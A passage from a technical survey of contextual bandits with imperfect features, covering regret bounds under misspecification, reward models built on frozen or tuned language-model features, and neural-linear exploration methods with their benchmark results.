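Σ_a ρ(a) · Δ(a) · φ(b)ᵀG⁻¹φ(a).

Each Δ(a) is at most ε in size, but the terms in the sum may all have the same sign. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most ε times the width of b, and so at most ε√(2d). An action that maximises the fitted prediction is therefore at most 2ε(1 + √(2d)) worse than the best action.

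For noisy rewards and a fixed set of K actions whose mean rewards differ by at most 1, Lattimore and colleagues bound the regret after T rounds by a constant times

√(dT · log(KT)) + ε√d · T · log T.

The first term becomes negligible per round as T grows, but the second does not. With d = 4,096 and ε = 0.01, ε√d is 0.64 per round before constants and logarithms, which is most of the range when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The guarantee for noiseless queries has explicit constants and gives 1.83, more than the whole range. Lattimore and colleagues prove that, with a million actions, a regret of 0.061 per round is unavoidable on some problems for the first half million rounds. In this case, the worst-case regret per round from a 1% error is therefore between 6% and 100% of the reward range.

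This amplification does not occur in ordinary supervised learning. Lattimore and colleagues note that if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, the average squared error of least squares is of order d/n + ε² for n noiseless observations, with no factor of d on ε². The amplification arises because a learner that searches for the best action does not choose inputs at random. A reward model can therefore have high accuracy on held-out data and still mislead a policy that looks for its highest scores.

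### Exact regression with a confidence width is not enough

LinUCB, the standard algorithm for linear contextual bandits, combines ridge regression with an exploration bonus proportional to the width. Lattimore and colleagues give an example with only two features where LinUCB fails, however small ε is. The best linear function has θ = (½, −½). In the first half of the rounds, the learner has only one action, with features (ε, 0) in odd rounds and (0, ε) in even rounds. The best linear function predicts rewards of ε/2 and −ε/2, while the true rewards are −ε/2 and ε/2. Each prediction is off by only ε, but ridge regression on enough of these rewards gives a head close to (−½, ½), with both signs wrong.

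In the second half, the learner chooses between an action with features (2, 1) and true reward ½ and an action with features (0, 0) and reward 0. It estimates the first action's reward at close to −½. The confidence width is small after so many rounds, so LinUCB plays the zero action every time and loses ½ per round. The width accounts only for random noise, so it shrinks as the noise averages out even though the error from misspecification remains.

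If ε is known, adding ε · Σ_s |φ(a)ᵀV⁻¹φ_s| to the bonus solves this. The sum runs over all past rounds, and the term is the largest error that misspecification could have caused in the estimate for action a. The regret is then of order d√T · log T + ε√(d log T) · T. In practice ε is unknown. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to know it by combining several copies of a generalised SquareCB, each with different settings. The total regret is of order d√T · log T + ε√d · T.

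Foster and colleagues also replace the worst-case ε with an average over rounds. They take the largest squared error over the available actions in each round, and define ε as the square root of the mean of these. If the features have an error of 0.5 on 1% of prompts and are perfect on the rest, the worst-case ε is 0.5 but the average ε is 0.05. A small average ε is a more plausible assumption for language-model features, which probably suit common prompts better than strange ones.

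### Why few candidate responses help

When the learner chooses among K actions in each round, the factor √d can become √K. This follows from the inequality behind SquareCB, which holds whatever the true losses are. Without realizability, the best function in F may itself be off by ε in each round, so the oracle's expected total squared error rises from Reg_Sq(T) to at most Reg_Sq(T) + ε²T. With the best choice of γ, this gives

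expected regret ≤ √(2KT · Reg_Sq(T)) + ε√(2K) · T.

For ε = 0.01 the second term costs 0.028 per round with 4 candidates and 0.057 with 16. The number of features affects only the first term, which shrinks per round as T grows. (This choice of γ requires knowledge of ε, but the method of Foster and colleagues achieves the same √K scaling without it.)

The square root arises because an average squared error of ε² over K equally played actions could come entirely from one action, whose error would then be ε√K. If there are few actions, the learner can try each one often enough to detect a large error, but if there are millions, it has to extrapolate from about d well-chosen ones, and √d replaces √K.

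The small regret for K = 4 is encouraging for a system that samples a few responses to each prompt and shows one of them. But the regret is relative to the best of the K candidates, even if all of them are poor. A policy trained to maximise the reward model's score can move towards any response, so the result for K = 4 does not carry over to it.

### Errors that shrink near the best action

The extra regret from imperfect features disappears if the errors are small enough compared with the differences between actions. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, let Δ be the smallest gap between the best action and any worse one. If ε is below about Δ/√d, their algorithm achieves regret of order d²/Δ up to logarithms, the same as with perfect features, by fitting θ only to rounds with large uncertainty.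 With d = 4,096 and ε = 0.01, Δ would have to exceed about 0.64, but many prompts have two responses of nearly equal quality.

*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) replaces the single ε with an error limit of ρg for an action whose reward is g below the best. Unmodified LinUCB tolerates ρ of order 1/(d√log T), and a new elimination algorithm tolerates ρ of order 1/√d. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) also reaches 1/√d, with regret of order d√T up to logarithms. With ρ = 1/√d and d = 4,096, the error can be at most about 0.005 for an action 0.3 below the best and must be zero for the best action.

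The hidden-reward example shows why 1/√d is the natural limit on ρ. In that example ρ = ε/δ, so the exponent in the lower bound is ρ²(d − 1)/8. At ρ = 1/√d the exponent is about 1/8, so the bound no longer grows exponentially with d.

### The fit to comparisons depends on which comparisons people make

These bounds all concern numerical rewards. When the data are comparisons, the logistic fit minimises an average loss over pairs of responses, weighted by how often annotators compare each pair. If some θ expresses the reward exactly, it gives the lowest possible expected loss on every pair, so the weights do not affect the result in the limit of unlimited data. If no θ does, improving the fit on one pair can worsen it on another, so the result depends on the weights.

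In the earlier example, the true reward is x², the only feature is x, and options −1 and 1 each beat option 0 with probability 0.73. If a fraction q of the comparisons are between options 1 and 0, and the rest are between options −1 and 0, then with unlimited data the fitted head θ satisfies σ(θ) = 0.27 + 0.46q.

| Share of comparisons with option 1 | Fitted θ | Fitted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.78 | −1, then 0, then 1 |
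| 50% | 0 | all equal |
| 90% | 0.78 | 1, then 0, then −1 |

The annotators' preferences are the same in all three rows, and each fit is the exact global minimum. But the fits in two of the rows rank one of the best options last, and it is a different option in each.

The sigmoid adds a second kind of weighting. Each pair influences θ in proportion to the error in its predicted probability, so an error of 1 in the reward difference matters much more for close contests. Predicting a difference of 1 when the true difference is 0 puts the probability off by 0.23, while predicting 4 when the true difference is 5 puts it off by only 0.011. A misspecified logistic fit therefore tends to be accurate on close contests at the expense of accuracy about the size of large differences.

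This complicates active learning. A learner that requests labels for the pairs with the largest width changes the weights, so even with unlimited labels it can end up with a different head from one fitted to randomly chosen pairs. Training a policy also changes which responses people see and compare. Developers can reweight the data to match the pairs the reward model will have to judge, but often they don't know those pairs in advance. Du and colleagues interpret their lower bound in a similar way, saying that the learner does not know under which distribution it should minimise its prediction error.

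### Two perfect feature maps can differ in regret

Even when features express the reward exactly, some make exploration much cheaper than others. In *Leveraging Good Representations in Linear Contextual Bandits*, Papini, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2021) study a condition called HLS, after Hao, Lattimore and Szepesvári. It requires that the features of the best actions, taken over all contexts x, span the whole feature space:

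λ_min(E[φ*(x) φ*(x)ᵀ]) > 0,

where φ*(x) is the feature vector of the best action in context x and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue.

Suppose two contexts are equally common, and in each one the better of two actions has reward 1 and the other has reward ½. Two different feature maps each express these rewards exactly with θ = (1, 1).

| | Map A: best | Map A: other | Map B: best | Map B: other |
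|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | (1, 0) | (0, ½) | (1, 0) | (0, ½) |
| Context 2 | (0, 1) | (½, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, ½) |

After 500 plays of the best action in each context, with λ = 1, the width of the inferior action (0, ½) is 0.022 under map A and still 0.5 under map B. Under map A, the best action in one context provides the information needed to reject the inferior action in the other. Under map B, only the inferior action provides information about the second feature, so LinUCB has to replay it occasionally.

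Papini and colleagues prove that under HLS, LinUCB's total regret stays below a constant however large T is. They assume that the features express the reward exactly, that contexts are drawn independently from one distribution, and that every wrong action adds at least Δ > 0 to the regret. LinUCB plays wrong actions only on the order of (d log t/Δ)² times in t rounds, so it almost always plays the best actions. Under HLS, playing the best actions makes the smallest eigenvalue of V grow in proportion to t. The regret in a round is at most a slowly growing factor divided by the square root of that eigenvalue. Once this bound falls below Δ, the regret in a round must be zero, because any wrong action would add at least Δ.

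The constant can be very large. For map A, with Δ = ½, noise of scale 1 and a failure probability of 10%, the formula of Papini and colleagues guarantees no further mistakes only after about 900 million rounds.

*Scalable Representation Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits with Constant Regret Guarantees* (Tirinzoni, Papini and colleagues, 2022) introduces BanditSRL, an algorithm that looks for features with this property while it learns. At intervals it discards every feature map whose squared error on past data is too high to be consistent with an exact fit. It then picks the remaining map for which the smallest eigenvalue of Σ φφᵀ over the actions played so far, adjusted for the scale of the features, is largest. The algorithm cannot compute the HLS eigenvalue because it doesn't know the best actions. But any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T plays the best actions more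 and more often, so the observed matrix comes to resemble the one in the HLS definition.

Between updates, BanditSRL tests whether to explore. It compares the action with the highest estimated reward to each alternative, dividing the difference in estimated reward by the width of the feature difference. If the smallest ratio exceeds the confidence radius, it plays the leading action. Otherwise, an ordinary bandit algorithm chooses. The neural version uses gradient descent to minimise the squared error and an eigenvalue penalty together. The intervals between updates grow geometrically, like FALCON's epochs, so retraining is rare. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that the penalty improves performance on several benchmarks built from standard data sets.

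Both papers use numerical rewards, and the idea does not transfer directly to duels. A learner that has found the best response would choose it for both sides of the comparison. The feature difference would then be zero, so the Gram matrix would not grow, even if the features of the best responses span the space.

### Frozen and tuned reward models in practice

No one can measure the worst-case ε of a language model's features, because that would require the true reward of every response, so the available evidence is indirect. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared small reward heads on a frozen model with reward models whose language model was also tuned using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each reward model had only about 1,000 labelled comparisons, drawn from TruthfulQA (truthfulness), PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) or a red-teaming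 set of adversarial prompts.

SparseRM takes hidden states from layer 31 of Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-it. A sparse autoencoder, a second network, rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Liu and colleagues select from this dictionary 128 directions that are active more often for preferred responses than for rejected ones, and 128 with the opposite pattern. They train a small reward head on the inner products of the hidden state with these 256 directions. They also train a head on the full hidden state and one on random directions. The table gives accuracy on held-out comparisons, in percent.

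| Input to the head | SafeRLHF | Red-teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| 256 selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |

SparseRM was more accurate than all four tuned reward models on TruthfulQA and than most of them on the other two sets, with 0.13 million trained parameters against 39 to 108 million. So with 1,000 labels, freezing the features lost little or no accuracy. The comparison favours frozen features, though, because 1,000 labels are very few for tuning tens of millions of parameters, and it does not show how much full fine-tuning on a large data set would gain. SparseRM's head also has a hidden layer of 512 units and a margin loss, so it is not neural-linear. Replacing the margin loss with the Bradley-Terry loss lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.2 points.

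The random directions score only 1.7 to 2.9 points below the full hidden state, which suggests that a few hundred numbers carry most of the information these comparisons require. The worst-case penalty grows with √d, which is another reason to use fewer features.

Liu and colleagues also tested the reward models on responses from the policy itself, which differ from the training data. In each of five rounds, Gemma generated pairs of responses, the reward model filtered out pairs whose order did not match its rewards, and Gemma trained on the rest. The scores below are the final policy's accuracy in percent.

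| Reward model | Language model | SafeRLHF | Red-teaming | TruthfulQA, single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.1 | 58.9 | 62.0 |
| StandardRM | tuned | 78.7 | 59.3 | 62.5 |
| GeneralizableRM | tuned | 78.9 | 61.2 | 64.2 |
| GRAM | tuned | 79.3 | 60.7 | 64.7 |
| JudgeLM | tuned | 78.8 | 60.1 | 63.7 |
| Head on full hidden state | frozen | 78.7 | 59.5 | 64.9 |
| SparseRM | frozen | 79.9 | 60.4 | 65.2 |

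The head on the full hidden state matches or beats SparseRM on held-out comparisons but leads to a slightly worse policy on all three tests. Liu and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, and the pattern is consistent with held-out accuracy missing errors that matter once the responses change. But the policies' scores differ by only 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3 points, and with 1,000 test examples the standard error of a single score near 79% is about 1.3 points. Liu and colleagues also report the best of five rounds for each method, so every score is partly luck. The results give no sign that frozen features do worse than tuned ones under this shift, but they are too noisy to rank the two frozen heads.

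## Neural-linear Thompson sampling and the problem of changing features

Frozen features suit a learner that can take them from a good language model, but a learner that starts from raw data has to train φ on the same feedback it uses to fit the head. Most experiments that train φ this way use contextual bandits with numerical rewards, and most choose actions by Thompson sampling.

### Sampling a head

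Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores at random instead of adding a bonus for uncertainty. The learner keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions, draws one of them, and plays the action that would be best if the draw were true. With ridge regression on fixed features and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the distribution over heads is

θ ~ N(θ̂, σ²V⁻¹).

The sampled reward of a feature vector u then has mean θ̂ · u and a standard deviation of σ times the confidence width of u. Suppose σ is 0.5 and two actions with separate heads have estimated rewards of 0.5 and 0.4. If their widths are 0.1 and 1, the second action has the higher sampled reward about 42% of the time. Once its width has also fallen to 0.1, this happens about 8% of the time.

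Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, applied this to the last hidden layer of a small network. Each action has its own head θ_a, with its own V_a and b_a. The learner repeats four steps.

1. It runs the new context through the network and takes the 100 values of the last hidden layer as φ.
2. For each action, it samples a noise level and then a head, and it plays the action with the highest θ_a · φ.
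3. It adds the observed reward to V_a and b_a for the action it played.
4. Every 20 rounds, it trains the network on 20 mini-batches of 512 past observations. It then recomputes φ for every stored observation and rebuilds every V_a and b_a.

The network also has its own output layer, which is needed for training but isn't used to choose actions. Riquelme and colleagues tried limiting the stored data but abandoned the approach because the network lost what it had learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

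When the features are fixed and can express the reward, a known theorem bounds the regret of linear Thompson sampling by order d^(3/2)·√T, up to logarithmic factors. Zahavy and Mannor (2019), in *Neural Linear Bandits*, point out that the proof does not cover the version that also samples the noise level, because the sampled heads then follow a distribution with heavier tails than a Gaussian. The design therefore has no regret guarantee even with fixed features.

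### The 2018 benchmark and later comparisons

Riquelme and colleagues turned eight data sets into bandit problems and ran every algorithm 50 times on each. In Statlog, for example, the learner sees nine measurements from a space shuttle and receives a reward of 1 for naming the correct state of its radiator system. The table compares three learners whose settings the researchers chose in advance. It gives total regret as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random.

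| Data set | Rounds | Bayesian linear regression on raw contexts | Neural-linear | Network, greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 50,000 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| Statlog | 43,500 | 7.3 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Covertype | 150,000 | 34.0 | 29.9 | 27.7 |
| Financial | 3,713 | 5.7 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| Jester | 19,181 | 61.9 | 75.4 | 69.9 |
| Adult | 45,222 | 76.8 | 87.3 | 83.1 |
| Census | 250,000 | 32.6 | 55.3 | 38.6 |
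| Song | 250,000 | 86.1 | 95.2 | 91.6 |

Neural-linear had lower regret than the plain linear method on only three data sets, and the linear method had the best average rank of all the algorithms tested, 13.9 against 22.0. Neural-linear also lost to the greedy network on five data sets, but it beat the greedy network on all eight after Riquelme and colleagues tuned both on Statlog. So exploration through the last layer helped a suitably tuned network, but the network was unnecessary on most of these problems.

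The wheel bandit, an artificial problem, tests exploration more directly. Contexts are random points in a disc. One action always gives a reward of about 1.2. The other four usually give about 1, but in an outer ring one of them gives about 50. When the ring contains about 10% of the contexts, the greedy network has 105% of the regret of random choice, because it settles on the safe action. Neural-linear has 11%, and so does Bayesian linear regression on the raw coordinates. The gain on this problem therefore comes from sampling, and the learned features add nothing.

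Riquelme and colleagues attribute neural-linear's strong performance to its exact regression on the last layer. Methods that train the features and the uncertainty estimates together by gradient descent have to act before those estimates have converged, and these methods performed badly. The researchers tested this explanation on a purely linear model, where one such method, variational inference, has an exact solution. The gradient-trained version improved with more training but always did worse than the exact solution.

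Later comparisons found similarly mixed results. Zahavy and Mannor ran ten data sets for 5,000 rounds each, and linear Thompson sampling earned more than neural-linear on five of them. Two results reversed those of the earlier study. Neural-linear had beaten the linear method on Covertype over 150,000 rounds but lost over 5,000, and it had lost on Census over 250,000 rounds but won over 5,000. A network should benefit from more data, which would explain the Covertype reversal but not the Census one. Training settings may explain Census. They seem to matter a great deal, since tuning on Statlog had cut neural-linear's regret on Census from 55% to 37%.

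Duran-Martin, Kara and Murphy (2021), in *Efficient Online Bayesian Inference for Neural Bandits*, found that most methods performed similarly on these data sets, with differences often smaller than the error bars. They consider the benchmark too simple to rank neural bandit algorithms reliably.

### Why old statistics fail after retraining

Rebuilding V and b after each retraining takes a lot of computation, but a small example shows why the learner can't skip it. Suppose there are two features, λ = 1, and the learner has observed one input, A, 100 times. A's feature vector is e₁ = (1, 0), so V has 101 and 1 on its diagonal and A's width is about 0.1. Retraining then changes A's feature vector to e₂ = (0, 1) and gives the feature vector e₁ to B, an input the learner has never observed.

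| | Width of A | Width of B |
|---|---|---|
| Old V with new features | 1 | 0.1 |
| V recomputed from stored inputs | 0.1 | 1 |

Under the old V, B appears well explored and A appears unexplored. The old head is wrong too. If A's rewards averaged 0.5, the head is (0.495, 0), which predicts 0.495 for B and 0 for A.

Keeping the old statistics can make the learner miss a better option permanently. Suppose B's true reward is 0.9, another option has a known reward of 0.6, and the learner scores each option by its estimated reward plus a bonus equal to the width. With the old statistics, B scores 0.59, so the learner never tries it. With recomputed statistics, B has an estimated reward of 0 and a bonus of 1, so the learner tries it immediately.

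There is one case in which the learner can update the statistics without the old data. Suppose every new feature vector is an invertible matrix M times the old one, and write S for the sum of outer products without the ridge term. Then

S_new = M S Mᵀ, b_new = M b, θ*_new = (M⁻¹)ᵀ θ*.

Adding λI to S_new gives exactly the matrix from full recomputation. The translation has to exclude the ridge term, because M(λI)Mᵀ equals λI only when M is a rotation or reflection. If M doubles every feature, for example, translating the ridge term as well gives an unexplored direction four times the intended penalty and half the width it would have under full recomputation. The same method works for comparisons, since a feature difference v becomes Mv.

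In the example, if B was at e₂ before retraining, M swaps the two coordinates and the translation is exact. But if B was also at e₁, no M works, because it would have to send e₁ to two different places. The old V records 100 observations at e₁ but not which input they came from. This problem is common because networks often improve by learning to separate inputs they used to map to the same features. The learner then needs the raw data to determine which of those inputs it has seen.

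### Two problems that recomputation leaves

Even a learner that stores everything lacks a regret guarantee, for two further reasons.

One problem is that retraining changes the parameter being estimated. Proofs for linear bandits assume a single θ* and a matrix V that only grows, which keeps the sum of the squared widths of the chosen actions at order d log T. Each new φ has its own best head, and recomputing V can shrink it in some directions. In the worst case, each retraining lets the squared widths add up to order d log T again, so with R retrainings the sum can reach order R · d log T. This multiplies the regret bound by √R, even if each version of the features expresses the reward exactly. If the intervals between retrainings double, like FALCON's epochs, R is only about 20 after a million rounds and the factor is about 4.5. If the learner retrains every 20 rounds, as in the 2018 benchmark,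 R is T/20 and the bound grows in proportion to T.

The other is that the learner uses each label twice. Choosing actions based on past rewards already makes the data dependent, as Riquelme and colleagues discuss, and the standard confidence bounds allow for this. But the bounds require each feature vector to be fixed before the learner sees the noise in the corresponding reward. Retraining violates this, because the new φ depends on the noise in all past labels and the learner then fits the head to the same labels. Riquelme and colleagues do not analyse this dependence. The argument below is a derivation from the standard error formula.

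Write η_i for the noise in the i-th reward. The error of ridge regression is

θ̂ − θ* = V⁻¹(Σ φ_i η_i − λθ*).

If φ_i is fixed before η_i appears, the terms of the sum tend to cancel. Suppose 100 different inputs each have a true reward of 0, and the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The single feature is also +1 or −1, and λ = 1. With the feature fixed in advance, the sum has a standard deviation of 10, so θ̂ is typically about 0.1 away from the correct value of 0. The usual 95% confidence bound on the error is 0.32.

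If the network trains on the labels until each input's feature equals its label, the sum becomes 100 and θ̂ becomes 0.99, but the width is still 0.1. Much weaker overfitting also breaks the bound. If training only picks the feature that correlates best with the labels from 1,000 random ones, θ̂ is typically about 0.34 away from 0, just outside the bound.

If the feature map comes from a list of N possible maps, replacing the failure probability δ with δ/N makes the bound valid again. For the 1,000 features, this raises the bound from 0.32 to 0.49. A network can produce far more feature maps than this. The network in the 2018 benchmark has 10,000 weights between its two hidden layers alone, so a correction that grows with the number of weights would make the bound useless at these sample sizes.

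The learner could instead keep each feature vector as originally computed, as Oh and colleagues do in their Gram matrix for duels. Each vector then depends only on earlier noise, but V mixes coordinates from many versions of the network. A learner with a changing φ therefore has to either keep outdated feature vectors or fit the head with labels that also trained φ. Very wide networks reduce both problems by keeping φ almost constant, and a learner that freezes φ and collects fresh labels for the head avoids both.

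### Likelihood matching

Recomputation also requires the learner to store every past observation. Suppose it keeps only the latest 100 for each action and rebuilds V from these after every retraining. With λ = 1 and features of length 1, no width can fall below about 0.1, so the learner never stops exploring bad actions. When Zahavy and Mannor tried this on Statlog, regret jumped after each retraining.

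Their remedy, likelihood matching, tries to carry the old certainty over to the new features. For each action, the learner takes these steps.

1. Before retraining, it computes the squared width s_j² of each stored input x_j from the old features and the old V.
2. After retraining, it looks for a matrix P that gives the same squared widths with the new features, by minimising Σ_j (φ(x_j)ᵀ P φ(x_j) − s_j²)².
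3. It uses P⁻¹ in place of λI as the starting value of V, and takes the weights of the network's own output layer as the prior mean m.
4. It adds the stored observations, which gives θ̂ = (P⁻¹ + S)⁻¹(P⁻¹m + b), where S and b come from the stored data alone.

The objective in step 2 is ordinary least squares in the entries of P, with one constraint, that no vector may have a negative squared width under P. This makes the problem a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem with reliable solvers. The output weights are a useful prior mean because the network has trained on observations that the learner has since deleted.

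Zahavy and Mannor show that the method can reproduce the full-data regression exactly if every version of the features expresses the reward and the relevant matrices are invertible. Their argument also depends on the old and new features being linear functions of the raw context, so it is essentially the translation by M. Realizability does not imply this linearity, although they treat it as a consequence, because two feature maps could both include the true reward as one coordinate and have nothing else in common. They also concede that assuming realizable features "defeats the purpose of using neural networks", since a learner that already had such features would have little reason to train new ones.

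The matching needs realizability because it preserves the old confidence, whether or not that confidence was justified. If the old features did not distinguish two inputs with different rewards, the small confidence widths at those inputs were wrong, and P reproduces them.

The buffer also holds too little data to determine P. With 50 features, P has 1,275 free entries, and a buffer of 100 observations supplies only 100 equations. The widths of other inputs then depend on the solver or its starting point. Suppose the learner in the example of A and B has only A in its buffer and improves P by gradient descent, starting from the old V⁻¹, whose diagonal entries are 1/101 and 1. A is now at e₂, so the only equation constrains the second entry, which falls to 1/101. The first entry stays at 1/101, so B has a width of 0.1 although the learner has never seen it.

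*Online Limited Memory Neural-Linear Bandits with Likelihood Matching* (Nabati, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021) uses this kind of gradient descent in a faster version called LiM2. A single semidefinite program had taken 10 to 30 seconds on a laptop, so solving one for each of nine actions in each of 5,000 rounds would take 5 to 16 days. In each round, LiM2 instead takes one gradient step on the network and one on P, using the same mini-batch, and then removes any negative eigenvalues from P. The paper also relaxes the assumption slightly, requiring every φ that arises during training to express the reward only to within ε.

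Read literally, their pseudocode counts an observation once for every round it spends in the buffer, because in each round the code merges the stored observations into the starting matrix and then adds them again. Widths would therefore shrink even for actions the learner no longer plays.

### What the matching achieved in experiments

Nabati and colleagues tested the algorithms on 11 data sets, with ten runs of 5,000 rounds on each, using 50 features and a buffer of 100 observations per action. They scaled total reward so that random choice scores 0 and the best algorithm on each data set scores 1. The table gives averages over the data sets.

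| Learner | Treatment of past data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Neural-linear, full memory | recomputes all features | 0.914 |
| LiM2 | matches widths, takes prior mean from the network | 0.917 |
| Neural-linear with accumulated features | keeps old outer products unchanged | 0.832 |
| Mean matching only | takes prior mean from the network | 0.572 |
| No matching | uses the buffer alone | 0.588 |

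Almost all of the benefit comes from remembering how much the learner has explored. Carrying over only the mean is no better than carrying over nothing. Accumulating the old outer products unchanged, which mixes incompatible coordinates, closes about three quarters of the gap between no matching and LiM2. So on these data sets, discarding the old statistics hurt performance much more than leaving them stale. LiM2 still scores higher than the accumulated version on every data set, although the difference is often less than 0.05.

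The near tie between LiM2 and full memory is harder to interpret, because LiM2 trains its network every round and the full-memory learner trains only every 400 rounds. LiM2 scores higher on 8 of the 11 data sets. Nabati and colleagues attribute this to a regularising effect of noise, but LiM2's more frequently updated features could explain it equally well. Full memory has a clear advantage on Epileptic, where it scores 1.000 and LiM2 scores 0.684.

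The earlier version, which solved the semidefinite programs in full, gave less consistent results. Zahavy and Mannor report that matching increased the reward on eight of ten data sets. On Mushroom it raised the total reward from 7,613 to 10,923, slightly more than with full memory. On Smartphones it lowered the total from 2,852 to 2,660, compared with 3,644 with full memory.

Nabati and colleagues also checked whether drift occurs in networks of ordinary size. On Statlog, they tracked the network's tangent kernel, which stays constant in the lazy regime, for two fixed inputs. The kernel changed during a large part of training at every width they tried, from 50 to 1,024 units, though it changed less in the wider networks.

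### Memory and computing costs

Duran-Martin and colleagues compare how the compute and memory requirements of these methods grow. In the table, T is the number of rounds, R the number of retrainings, K the number of actions, d the number of features, n the size of an input and M the size of the buffer. C is the compute needed for one gradient evaluation, E the number of passes over the data per retraining, and J the number of updates of P per training step. The memory column leaves out the network's weights.

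| Method | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Neural-linear, full memory | K·d² + T·n | R·T·E·C + T·K·d³ |
| LiM2 | K·d² + M·n | R·M·E·J·(C + d³) + T·K·d³ |

At a fixed retraining interval, R is proportional to T, so the full-memory method takes time proportional to T². Memory matters less at the scale of these experiments. Covertype has 54 numbers per context, so 5,000 rounds fill about one megabyte. LiM2 stores only 700 contexts, but it also has to update P, which requires an eigenvalue calculation of order d³ at each step. Duran-Martin and colleagues describe LiM2 as very slow in practice.

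The retraining schedule matters more than the choice between these two methods. Over a million rounds with retraining every 400, recomputing the features takes about 1.25 billion passes through the network. If the learner retrains only when its data set has doubled, it takes about a million passes, roughly one per observation. A doubling schedule also limits how much retraining weakens the regret bound, but the features stay out of date for longer.

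Likelihood matching looks unpromising for reward models built on large language models. With 4,096 features, P has about 8.4 million free entries, so a buffer of 10,000 comparisons would provide one equation for every 840 unknowns. Each eigenvalue calculation would take about 70 billion operations. By contrast, storing the text of past comparisons takes little memory, and most of the computation is in running it through the model again.

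Duran-Martin and colleagues use another method to keep the coordinates from changing. After a warm-up period, they restrict the weights of the whole network to W = Az + W₀, where A and W₀ stay fixed and z has only a few hundred entries. An extended Kalman filter then tracks the mean and covariance of z by approximating the network as linear around the current estimate. Because the mean and covariance describe z and not φ, retraining can't make them refer to the wrong coordinates. Memory use also stays constant over time. However, the fit is no longer exact, and the method has no regret bound.

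They compared it with neural-linear in a simulated film recommender, built from the ratings that 943 users gave to 20 films. The Kalman filter received by far the most reward, followed by plain linear regression and then neural-linear. Adding a second hidden layer made neural-linear worse. Duran-Martin and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, since neural-linear does not measure uncertainty about φ itself. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the filter also beat neural-linear that had unlimited memory, with all three networks they tried.

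In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) nonetheless tested neural-linear exploration live on a short-form video platform with billions of users. The method was attractive because it can add exploration to an existing neural ranking model. They note that ordinary A/B tests of exploration often show no gain in engagement, or even a loss, because they miss the long-term benefits. They therefore designed experiments to measure how exploration enlarges the pool of videos the system can usefully recommend, and how a larger pool affects users' long-term experience.

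## Neural-LinUCB: a regret bound while the network is still being trained

A learner that retrains its features can either recompute its old statistics or leave them as they are. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2020) leave them unchanged in *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*. They prove a regret bound of order √T for their algorithm, Neural-LinUCB, and describe the result as the first theoretical proof that a neural-linear scheme converges. The proof assumes a network so wide that training barely changes its weights, and a stability condition that conflicts with the proof's conclusion.

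### How the algorithm works

Neural-LinUCB works with numerical rewards and uses LinUCB's exploration bonus instead of Thompson sampling. All actions share one head. The last hidden layer has d units, where d is the dimension of the raw input, and the other hidden layers have m units each.

1. It runs each of the K actions through the network with the current weights W to get the feature vectors φ.
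2. It plays the action with the highest θ · φ + α · ‖φ‖_{V⁻¹}, where α sets the size of the exploration bonus.
3. It adds the new observation to V and b and refits the head by ridge regression.
4. After every H rounds, it retrains the hidden layers with n steps of gradient descent, always starting from the same random weights W₀.

Retraining minimises Σ (θ_i · φ(x_i; W) − r_i)² over past observations, where θ_i is the head from round i, not the current one. The new features must therefore fit the rewards through the old heads, which discourages the feature coordinates from changing. Each retraining also restarts from W₀, so changes do not accumulate across retrainings.

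The learner never rebuilds V or b. The stored vectors keep their original values, so the standard confidence bounds still cover the noise. But V mixes vectors from different versions of the network (150 versions if T = 15,000 and H = 100), and the proof has to show that a single head θ* works for all of them.

### The lazy regime

Very wide networks make such a proof easier because their weights hardly need to move. Consider a network with one hidden layer of m units,

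f(x) = (1/√m) · Σ_j a_j · g(w_j · x),

where each a_j is +1 or −1, g is a smooth curve, and each w_j starts at a random value of about size 1. Suppose training has to raise the output for some input by about 1. Moving a single w_j by a small amount changes the output by about 1/√m of that amount. If all m units move by 1/√m in the helpful direction, the total change is m · (1/√m) · (1/√m) = 1. Each weight moves by about 0.1 when m = 100, but by only 0.001 when m is a million.

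The curvature of g depends on the square of each movement, so it contributes only about m · (1/√m) · (1/m) = 1/√m to the output. As the network gets wider, its output therefore approaches a linear function of its weights:

f(x; W) ≈ f(x; W₀) + ∇f(x; W₀) · (W − W₀).

The gradient ∇f(x; W₀) acts as a feature vector for x that depends on the random starting weights but not on the data. This is the lazy regime. The neural tangent kernel of two inputs is the inner product of their gradients.

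Let N be the matrix of kernel values for all TK inputs the learner will receive. Xu and colleagues assume its smallest eigenvalue is at least some λ₀ > 0. So no input's gradient is a linear combination of the others, and small changes to the weights can match any list r of rewards. The distance the weights must move is proportional to √(rᵀN⁻¹r).

Suppose two inputs each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and ρ with each other. The smallest eigenvalue of N is then 1 − ρ. If the rewards are 1 and 0, √(rᵀN⁻¹r) is 1.15 for ρ = 0.5 and 7.1 for ρ = 0.99. The second value is larger because the network has to fit different rewards to two inputs that are nearly identical under the kernel. If both rewards are 1, the value for ρ = 0.99 is only 1.0.

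### How the proof deals with stale features

Xu and colleagues show that in every round t, the true reward of every action has the form

r(x) = θ* · φ(x; W_{t−1}) + c(x).

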